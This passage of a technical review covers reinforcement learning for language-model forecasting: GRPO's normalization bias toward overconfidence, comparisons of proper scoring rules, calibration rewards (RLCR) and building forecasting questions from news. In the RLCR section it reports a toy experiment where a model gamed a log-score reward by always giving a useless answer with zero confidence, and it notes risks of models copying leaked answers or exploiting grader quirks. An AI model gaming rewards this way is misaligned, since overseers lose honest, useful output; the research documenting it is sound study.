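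With two rollouts, GRPO therefore uses only which forecast was closer to the outcome. The earlier experiment that ranked pairs of forecasts used the same signal, and it has the same bias towards extremes. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the rewards within each group also matter. But GRPO still rescales each group's rewards to the same overall spread, whether the outcome was surprising or expected, and this removes the heavy penalty for a confident mistake.

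### A target that moves away

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, a paper on training a research agent to forecast, worked out what probability the divided rewards favour. Let $q(k)$ be the true chance of outcome $k$, given the evidence the model has. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation, across the model's possible forecasts, of the rewards they would receive if $k$ happened. For large groups, their Proposition 2 gives the target

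$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. Outcome $k$ happens in a fraction $q(k)$ of cases, and in each of them GRPO divides the advantages by about $\sigma_k$. The outcome's total weight in training is then $q(k)/\sigma_k$ instead of $q(k)$. On average, the model gets the same update, up to a constant factor, as it would without the division in a world where the outcomes had probabilities $\tilde q$. In that world a proper scoring rule makes $\tilde q$ the best report. The target matches the true probabilities only when the spreads are equal for all outcomes.

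Subtracting the average reward does not cause this problem, because it leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. It only multiplies that update by $1-1/G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, or by three quarters for a group of four.

For a yes-or-no question, the spreads depend on where the forecasts lie. Suppose they sit close together around $m$, with a small spread $s$. If the event happens, a forecast $r$ earns $-(1-r)^2$, which has slope $2(1-m)$ at $m$. If it doesn't, the reward is $-r^2$, with slope $-2m$. The spread of the rewards is roughly the size of the slope times the spread of the forecasts, so

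$$\sigma_{\text{yes}} \approx 2(1-m)s, \qquad \sigma_{\text{no}} \approx 2ms$$

Ignoring $\epsilon$ and putting these into the formula gives

$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{no}}}{\sigma_{\text{yes}}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}$$

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds.

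Suppose again that an event has a true chance of 70%. When the model forecasts 50%, its odds are 1 and the target is 70%, the correct value. When its forecast reaches 60%, the target is 78%. At 70%, where training ought to stop, the target odds are $2.33 \times 2.33 = 5.44$, or about 84.5%. When the forecast reaches 84.5%, the target is about 93%. Whenever the true chance is above one half, the target is higher than the current forecast, so the forecast can settle only at the top of the scale. When the true chance is below one half, the forecast falls to the bottom. If the true chance is exactly one half, the target equals the current forecast, so training doesn't correct a model that forecasts 80%.

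Bereket and Leskovec had found this feedback loop numerically, using groups of 1,000 forecasts and a true probability of 0.7. When the forecasts were spread evenly over the scale, GRPO's average advantages were close to the true ones. When the forecasts were concentrated around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of bolder forecasts, and it overestimated this even more when the forecasts were near the top of the scale.

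Switching to another scoring rule doesn't help. For any smooth proper rule, the slopes are $(1-m)w(m)$ when the event happens and $-m\,w(m)$ when it doesn't, where $w$ is a weighting function that depends on the rule. Turtel and colleagues use this form to define two of the rules they compare. Because $w(m)$ cancels in the ratio of the slopes, the log score and the Brier score have the same moving target. Consistent with this, ordinary GRPO produced extreme forecasts in both the gene experiment, which used the log score, and the Polymarket experiment, which used the Brier score.

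The formula also explains why this overconfidence doesn't arise with mathematics problems. A problem with a fixed answer has only one possible outcome label, so GRPO divides by only one spread of rewards and can't distort the relative weight of different outcomes.

### Three candidates

With more than two outcomes, the distortion may not be overconfidence. For example, candidates A, B and C in an election might have true chances of 45%, 25% and 30%. One rollout gives them 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives them 30%, 50% and 20%. The first forecast is better because its expected Brier loss (the sum of the squared errors for all three candidates) is 0.06 lower.

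If A wins, the first forecast scores 0.54 higher than the second. If B wins, it scores 0.66 lower. If C wins, it scores only 0.06 lower, because both forecasts gave C 20% and C's victory is therefore almost no evidence about which was right. After the division, however, each difference counts as a full win or loss. The first forecast scores higher 45% of the time and lower 55% of the time, so training reinforces the second, which is less confident overall and has the wrong favourite.

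Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as sharp as the truth if more likely outcomes always have smaller reward spreads. Without that condition, the division may flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

### The same model with and without the division

Ye and colleagues then trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, in four separate runs. Two runs used the Brier score as the reward and two used the log score. One run in each pair kept the division. They tested the models on 3,188 forecasts, many of them for questions with several possible answers. The Brier score for such questions runs from 0 to 2, so the figures can't be compared with those for yes-or-no questions.

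| Reward in training | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Invalid forecasts with the division | Invalid forecasts without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. So both runs with the division did worse than the untrained model, and one did slightly worse than equal probabilities.

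In the pair trained on the Brier score, invalid forecasts account for about half the gap. Each receives the worst possible score, 2, and 121 of them raise the average by roughly 0.05. The pair trained on the log score is a cleaner comparison because its two runs produced about equally few invalid forecasts, and its gap is just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, removing the division still improved the scores significantly under both rewards. The accuracy of the model's top answer did not differ significantly.

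The division harmed calibration much more than discrimination. Models trained with it gave more concentrated probabilities than their accuracy justified. The general theory allows other distortions, but the one observed here was again overconfidence. The confidence intervals reflect variation between test questions, not between repeated training runs.

### What the division is good for

The division is meant to keep updates at a steady size. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that, for mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, it adapts the step size to each problem, with relatively larger steps where the rewards vary less and a larger step is safe. In their experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. *Learning to Correct* (2026) also reports faster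 learning with the division, on maze problems that allow more than one attempt.

Removing the division can cause problems when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) describes small models learning to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got the format right 76% of the time after training with the division and 0% without it. The forecasting runs with GLM-4.5-Air also included a penalty for bad format, but the version without the division produced fewer invalid answers or about as many, so the problem isn't universal.

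Large penalties are a more predictable source of instability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* notes that training without the division is more sensitive to outliers, but that the Brier score reduces this problem because no single loss can exceed 1. The log score has a similar bound only if forecasts are kept away from 0% and 100%. The gene experiment limited forecasts to between 1% and 99%, so the worst possible reward was $\ln 0.01$, or about −4.6.

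In a related task, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a target $p$ stated in the prompt. A correct answer scored 1, declining to answer scored 0, and a wrong answer scored $-p/(1-p)$, a penalty of 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. If a group contains only correct and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. With the division, the models declined about equally often whatever the target. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%.

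The penalties for high targets then caused sharp swings during training. He and colleagues dealt with them by multiplying all the rewards for a given target by $(1-p)^b$ and raising $b$ from 0 to 1 as training went on. This shrinks the largest penalties without changing when answering is worthwhile, because the same factor applies whether the answer is right or wrong. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a simpler version, subtracting the average and multiplying every advantage by 6.

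These adjustments are safe because the scale doesn't depend on the outcome. GRPO divides by a spread of rewards that does depend on the outcome, which biases the forecast. In principle, a trainer could keep a separate step size for each forecasting question by calculating the spread of rewards under both possible outcomes and dividing by the average of the two, whichever outcome occurred.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also add instability when rollouts nearly agree. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that it amplifies noise on prompts whose rewards vary little. Suppose three rollouts forecast 70% and a fourth forecasts 71%. If the event happens, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, which is too large for a one-point difference in forecasts. The only correct attempt out of four at an algebra problem would get the same advantage.

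### Outside the proofs

Proposition 2 assumes that all rollouts have the same evidence. In Ye and colleagues' system, each rollout runs its own searches, so one may find a decisive article that another misses. The true probability given the evidence then differs between rollouts, and the spread of rewards depends on what they found as well as how they judged it. The proposition also leaves out penalties for bad format, which change the spread too.

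The formula for the target holds in the limit of very large groups, and Bereket and Leskovec's derivation makes a similar assumption. The gene experiment used groups of only four rollouts, and Ye and colleagues used 16. Overconfidence still appeared at those sizes, but the formula may not predict how fast it develops.

Neither derivation includes a KL penalty, which penalises the model for drifting from the reference model. Ye and colleagues trained without one. Bereket and Leskovec used a weak one in the gene experiment, and it didn't prevent the overconfidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses the division together with such penalties, but only for right-or-wrong rewards. A strong penalty might well stop a forecast before it reached 99%, but the stopping point would depend on the reference model and the strength of the penalty as well as on the true chance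 of the event. Turtel and colleagues leave the penalty out of their training for much the same reason.

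## Five scoring rules tried on the same model

Without the division by the standard deviation, any strictly proper scoring rule should push a model towards honest probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different rule as its reward. All five improved, but they ended up as somewhat different forecasters.

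### The rules and their weights

Two of the five rewards are the log score and the negative Brier score. With $q$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, the formulas for the others are

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_{\text{spherical}} &= \frac{yq+(1-y)(1-q)}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}\\
S_{\alpha,\beta} &= -y\int_q^1(1-t)\,w(t)\,dt-(1-y)\int_0^q t\,w(t)\,dt
\end{aligned}
$$

The spherical reward is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of both outcomes' probabilities. A 90% forecast scores 0.99 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't.

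The last line defines the beta family, which Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) introduced in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. Its weight function is $w(t) = t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}/B(\alpha,\beta)$, where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Buja and colleagues show that every proper score is a mixture of penalties for simple decisions, such as taking an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. The weight $w(t)$ is how much it matters to be on the right side of the threshold $t$.

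Turtel and colleagues chose two members of the family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). Beta(2,8) has 98% of its weight below 50% and peaks at 12.5%. Under this rule, the penalty is 0.8 for a wrong forecast of 0% but only 0.2 for a wrong forecast of 100%. Beta(8,8) has more than 96% of its weight between 25% and 75%.

The other three rules have weight functions too. If the true probability is $p$, the slope of the expected reward at a forecast of $q$ is

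$$p(1-q)\,w(q) - (1-p)\,q\,w(q) = (p-q)\,w(q)$$

Under every rule the slope points towards $p$ and is zero only there. The rules differ in how steep it is.

| Rule | Weight at 2% | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 51.0 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Brier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spherical | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Beta(2,8) | 1.3 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

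The log score is most sensitive near 0% and 100%, the Brier score is equally sensitive everywhere, and the spherical score is somewhat more sensitive in the middle. Only comparisons within a row mean much, because multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which forecasts it favours.

### Choosing between 2% and 10%

Suppose one rollout forecasts 2% and another forecasts 10%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
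|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 2% | −0.9604 | −0.0004 |
| Brier reward for 10% | −0.8100 | −0.0100 |
| Gap | 0.150 in favour of 10% | 0.0096 in favour of 2% |
| Log reward for 2% | −3.912 | −0.020 |
| Log reward for 10% | −2.303 | −0.105 |
| Gap | 1.609 in favour of 10% | 0.085 in favour of 2% |

The log gaps are about ten times as large, but much of that is a matter of scale. The balance between the two columns matters more, because it determines which forecast scores better on average. The 10% forecast beats the 2% forecast when the event's true chance is above 6% under the Brier score, or above 5% under the log score. If the true chance is 5.5%, the Brier reward favours the 2% forecast and the log reward favours the 10% forecast. A proper rule guarantees only that the true probability scores best on average, and that probability may not be among the eight forecasts the model samples.

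Scoring rules also rank human forecasters differently. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, ranked ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15. One person who liked extreme forecasts came third on the Brier score and last on the log score.

Beta(8,8) gives the 2% forecast almost the same reward as the 10% one. When the event happens, the rewards differ by about 0.00003, compared with 0.12 for forecasts of 46% and 54%. Merkle and Steyvers call a rule "practically non-strict" when its reward barely changes over such wide ranges of forecasts.

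### One model, five rewards

The model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Turtel and colleagues trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. Each run had 200 steps with a batch size of 32, less than one full pass through the training set, and used eight rollouts per question. Every rule used the same learning rate and other settings. In the test, each model forecast every question five times.

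| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

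About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have a Brier score of 0.204. Training with each of the five rewards improved the model's Brier score. The log reward improved it by 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.030. Beta(8,8) improved it least, and the scores for the other four rewards were within 0.0032 of one another.

Training on a rule did not reliably give the best score on that rule. Of the five trained models, the one trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score, and the Brier-trained model had the best. Other models also beat the spherical and Beta(2,8) models on the rules those two were trained on. So the weights seem to have mattered mainly because they affected how well the model learned. Training on Beta(8,8) worked poorly here, probably because most of these events were unlikely and the Beta(8,8) reward hardly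 corrects low forecasts. The Beta(8,8) model's calibration error stayed close to the untrained model's.

### Bias, information and noise

Two of the co-authors, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had earlier helped to develop a method for separating the sources of forecasting error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with two tosses of a fair coin, where the forecaster must give the chance of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A forecaster with information, who sees the first toss, says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, which improves the expected score to 0.125. A noisy forecaster, who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, also says 0% or 50%, but the expected score worsens to 0.25. A biased forecaster, who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time,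 says 36%, for an expected score of about 0.20.

For real events, the method assumes a hidden, normally distributed quantity $Z_*$, with variance 1, that sums up everything relevant. The event happens if $Z_*$ is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another normal quantity, $Z_0$, and

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bias} &= E[Z_0]-E[Z_*]\\
\text{information} &= \text{Cov}(Z_0,Z_*)\\
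\text{noise} &= \text{Var}(Z_0)-\text{Cov}(Z_0,Z_*)
\end{aligned}
$$

Turtel and colleagues used this to estimate where each model's improvement came from. The figures below are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
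| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias contributed most to the improvement under every rule, though only barely under Beta(8,8). The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one, so a good part of what they learned was that the events in such questions usually don't happen. The clearest contrast is between the log reward, which reduced noise the most, and the Brier reward, which added the most information.

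Taking the median of five forecasts reduces the random variation between a model's answers, so the resulting improvement is a rough check on the noise estimates. The median improved the log-trained model's Brier score by 0.0026, the smallest gain of any model, and the Brier-trained model's by 0.0038. Someone who acts on single forecasts might therefore prefer the log reward, while the Brier reward's noise matters less when each answer combines several forecasts.

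### What survived three more runs

Each row in those tables comes from a single training run, and another run with different random choices would give different numbers. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each.

| Measure | Log reward: mean (range) | Brier reward: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1651 (0.1638 to 0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635 to 0.1682) |
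| Log score | −0.513 (−0.518 to −0.510) | −0.524 (−0.527 to −0.520) |
| ECE | 0.043 (0.031 to 0.063) | 0.066 (0.059 to 0.073) |
| AUROC | 0.740 (0.735 to 0.743) | 0.740 (0.733 to 0.752) |

The Brier reward's lead in Brier score and AUROC disappeared. Runs under the same rule differed by as much as the four best rules had in the main comparison, so the order of those four means little. The log reward kept its better average calibration, though its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. Only on log score did every log-reward run beat every Brier-reward run. With three runs per rule, that would happen one time in twenty if the rules were equivalent.

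The contrast in information and noise also persisted. Compared with the log reward, the Brier reward gained 2.5 percentage points from information but lost 2.3 to noise and 1.2 to bias. Under the statistical model, each difference has a probability above 99.9%.

This pattern could also come from exaggerated forecasts, even if the Brier-trained models got no more information from the news. Suppose a forecaster has no bias or noise and an information value of 0.30, on events that happen half the time. If the forecaster then moves every forecast away from 50%, so that 70% becomes 78% and the others move in proportion on the bell-curve scale, the formulas give an information value of 0.41 and a noise value of 0.15. The forecaster has learned nothing new, and AUROC doesn't change. In the repeated runs, the two rewards had the same average AUROC, and the Brier-trained models had worse calibration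 and log scores. More extreme forecasts would explain all of these results without any difference in the information behind the forecasts.

### The sevenfold difference in length

The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as many tokens as the spherical model. Turtel and colleagues gave every rule the same number of steps and rollouts, but longer rollouts use more computation and give the model more room to reason, so the rules did not have quite equal resources.

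Length alone can't explain the accuracy scores. The model with the longest answers had the worst Brier score among the trained models, and the log-trained model nearly matched the Brier-trained one with answers less than half as long. Length fits the information estimates better, since the two models with the longest answers also had the two largest gains from information. Perhaps longer reasoning helped them use more of the information in the articles. But these lengths come from one run per rule, so the differences may be due to chance in training, and the paper doesn't report lengths for the repeated runs. Using the same fixed token budget for all five rules would help show whether length matters.

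### Clipping

Turtel and colleagues limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Without this limit, forecasting 0% for an event with a 1% chance would give an infinite expected loss under the log score. With it, the expected loss is only 0.014 higher than for a forecast of 1%. The limit therefore prevents enormous updates but removes most of the log score's protection against false certainty.

It also leaves the log score proper but no longer strictly proper. If an event has a true chance of 0.05%, every report from 0% to 0.1% earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor reporting 0.05%.

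Ye and colleagues use a slightly different limit, which causes a bigger problem. They apply the 0.1% floor only to the probability of the outcome that occurred, so a model that forecasts 0% gets a perfect score of 0 when the event doesn't happen and loses only 6.9 when it does. They prove that this score is not proper, because when the true chance is 0.05%, forecasting 0% scores better on average than forecasting 0.05%. By the same calculation, 0% is the better forecast whenever the true chance is below about 0.27%. The effect is small, but it favours certainty, and clipping both ends avoids it.

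### Penalties for drifting

The KL penalty, which Turtel and colleagues left out, changes which forecast is best. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives the standard result for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the beta family):

$$\pi^*(\text{rollout}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rollout})\, e^{r/\beta}$$

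$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model generates the rollout, and $r$ is the reward, averaged over outcomes when these are uncertain. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and the reference model forecasts 10% in one rollout out of ten and 30% in the other nine. The expected Brier reward is 0.04 higher for the 10% forecast than for the 30% forecast. Without a penalty, the best policy always forecasts 10%. If $\beta$ is 0.04, the best policy forecasts 10% only 23% of the time.

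With the log score and the same $\beta$, the figure is 67%, because the log rewards are further apart. A shared KL penalty would therefore have constrained some of the five models more than others and made the comparison unfair.

### Brier and log in other hands

Mantic, a forecasting company that trained the same base model, reported in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* that the Brier score gave more stable training than the log score. It suggested that a bounded reward makes updates less variable, but the post gives no figures for the comparison. Clipping may explain why Turtel and colleagues report no such trouble with the log score, though Mantic's post doesn't mention it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an unbounded score can also backfire when the model chooses the answer whose probability it states.

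In the runs by Ye and colleagues without the division, the model trained on the Brier score did better on both scores than the model trained on the log score, with a log score of −1.515 against −1.542. In the repeats with GPT-OSS-120B, the log reward had the better average on both. Ye and colleagues ran each condition once and used the improper version of the log score, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but neither rule is reliably better.

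Tuning could change the order again. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), text generators learned fastest from the log score and slowest from the Brier score, using settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the log score. Turtel and colleagues used the same learning rate for all five rules, although the rewards differ widely in size, and did not tune the settings for each rule.

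## OpenForecaster: naming an answer and stating confidence in it

The forecasting questions so far came with their possible answers, usually yes and no. A question such as "Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025?" comes without a list, so the model has to produce a name and then state a probability that the name is right. A proper scoring rule for that probability isn't enough, because the model could score perfectly by giving an absurd name a probability of zero. The reward has to favour likely answers as well as accurate probabilities.

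### One point for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a simple fix, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer $y$ and a probability $q$ that the answer is correct. Let $c$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

or one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. An answer given with 60% confidence earns 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong.

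Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected Brier score is $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$, as for any yes-or-no event, so the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, the last term is zero and $p^2$ remains. An answer with a 60% chance is worth 0.36, one with a 20% chance is worth 0.04, and the absurd answer is worth nothing. The model does best by naming the likeliest answer and stating its real chance.

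Damani and colleagues prove a more general result. Let a correct answer earn $\lambda$ points, and let $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ be a proper scoring rule's penalties when the answer is right and wrong. With honest reports, likelier answers never earn less than unlikelier ones if and only if

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

This is because the left-hand side is how much the expected penalty rises, per unit of probability, when the model moves to a slightly likelier answer, and $\lambda$ is how much the expected reward for correctness rises. (The reported confidence $q$ changes too, but near the honest value a small change in $q$ barely affects the expected penalty.) For the Brier score the left-hand side is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so one point for a correct answer is just enough.

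### Why the log score can reward a wrong answer

With the log score, the left-hand side is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed bonus can outweigh it. If a correct answer earns one point, the expected reward for an honest report is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, log |
|---|---|---|
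| 0% (deliberately wrong, $q=0$) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log score, a good-faith answer with a 20% chance of being correct loses 0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing. A good-faith answer has to be about 65% likely to be correct before it scores better than the deliberately wrong one. Keeping forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Turtel and colleagues do, limits the problem, but a correct answer would then have to earn about seven points to restore the incentive to answer in good faith.

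Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model would learn to use this loophole. Each question had five options with hidden probabilities. The model saw up to five past draws and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. A model trained with the Brier version got 34.4% of the draws right, with a calibration error of 0.02. A model trained with the log version answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy, Brier score and calibration error were all zero, so it would have looked perfect on the last two measures alone.

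The log version showed no sign of collapse on real questions. On HotpotQA, a factual benchmark, it got 59.5% of the answers right, against 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues think whether collapse happens depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may matter too, because the toy task explicitly offered the useless answer, and training can only reinforce answers the model sometimes gives.

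Dropping the point for correctness is risky even when the reward keeps the Brier score. A model trained only on the Brier score of its confidence soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### Confidence on factual questions

HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 of these questions and removed one or both paragraphs from some of them, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. They used GRPO without standard-deviation normalization to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on a reward for correctness alone and another on RLCR's reward. They also trained a separate model to estimate how likely the first copy's answers were to be correct.

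AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. The last three columns show averages over six other benchmarks, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: Brier | HotpotQA: ECE | Others: accuracy | Others: AUROC | Others: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
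| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness alone, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone almost always stated a confidence close to 100%. This explains its HotpotQA scores, because a model that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score and a calibration error equal to its error rate, here 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.5. RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 with nearly the same accuracy.

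Much of that improvement could come from matching stated confidence to overall accuracy. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.24. Only the further drop to 0.21 required telling which answers were more likely to be wrong. RLCR learned to do this to some extent, as its AUROC of 0.69 shows.

The calibration error averaged 0.21 on the other benchmarks but varied widely. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got 12% of the questions right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. The model was probably overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. The model trained on correctness alone had an error of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because it was nearly certain of its answers and most answers on an easy test are right.

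RLCR also has the model write out reasons its answer might be wrong before it states a confidence. This helps calibration a little, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip this step, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Giving the same instructions to the model trained only on correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

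### Turning a news archive into questions

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of reward to real events. The team wanted open-ended questions partly because a model is much less likely to guess a name by luck than a yes or no. Prediction markets couldn't supply enough of these questions, so the team had language models write them from the news. They named the dataset OpenForesight and trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on it.

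OpenForecaster's questions came from 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. About three quarters of the articles were from *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times*, and the rest were from the *Irish Times*, Deutsche Welle and CNN. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions per article, each with background, a resolution date and a short answer. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, did most of the filtering.

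| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 writes three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Llama-4-Maverick rejects invalid questions | 295,274 |
| Llama-4-Maverick picks the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewriting and a text search remove giveaways | 150,500 |
| A filter removes numbers and other unsuitable answers | 62,279 |
| A date filter keeps questions that resolve after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

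Questions were most often rejected because the article didn't settle them unambiguously. To check the final set, Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B each question with its source article, and it produced the recorded answer 95% of the time. Building the training set cost about $2,200, and the final training run took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

### Questions that contain their own answers

The team had told DeepSeek-v3 not to reveal the answer, but more than 40% of the selected questions still contained it word for word in the title, background or resolution criteria. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact text caught the rest.

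They then trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data. It got worse at forecasting with 30,000 unfiltered questions and improved with 30,000 questions stripped of text that gave away the answer. It improved more with only 10,000 fully filtered questions, although those all came from *Forbes*, and the choice of source may have contributed. *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports this result in its abstract. A model rewarded for copying a name out of the question could learn to look there for the answer and be confident in what it finds, which would hurt its forecasts on clean test questions that contain no answer to copy.

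A text search can't catch a hint that points to the answer without naming it. One validation question asked who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitors. The untrained model named Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, with 95% confidence, because the news articles were about her. Later in training, the model correctly answered Marco Rubio. It explained that the question's background mentioned directives from the Secretary of State, an office Rubio held, so it reached the answer more by reading the question carefully than by forecasting.

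Each question also implies that something will happen, because it was written from an article about something that had happened. If the question is who will be confirmed as prime minister, the model can assume that somebody will be, so it gets no practice at judging whether an event will happen. This may be why training on 20,000 open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions also barely helped with open-ended ones. Chandak and colleagues therefore added about 2,000 Metaculus questions to the final run, in separate batches at the end.

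Outcomes could also leak because newspapers sometimes report an event long after it happened, so a model may find the answer in older articles. The team used only articles published up to a month before each question's resolution date, and took them from a frozen archive to avoid the leaks of live search engines. For the test set, they also had Grok 4.1 Fast search for the earliest date when the outcome was known, and found that only 64% of the questions had resolved within the test period. They skipped this check for the training questions because of the cost, so training probably rewarded the model on some of them for finding old news.

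### How much a correct long shot should pay

A program can't grade names by comparing text exactly, since "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" refer to the same person. During training, the small model Qwen3-4B judged whether each answer matched the recorded one. For the final tests, the researchers used Llama-4-Scout instead, in case OpenForecaster had learned to exploit quirks in Qwen3-4B's grading. The two graders agreed on about 97% of the answers, and the researchers' manual checks matched their grades more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek-AI had avoided neural graders for reasoning problems, but a model has little opportunity to mislead a grader that only compares a short answer with a known one.

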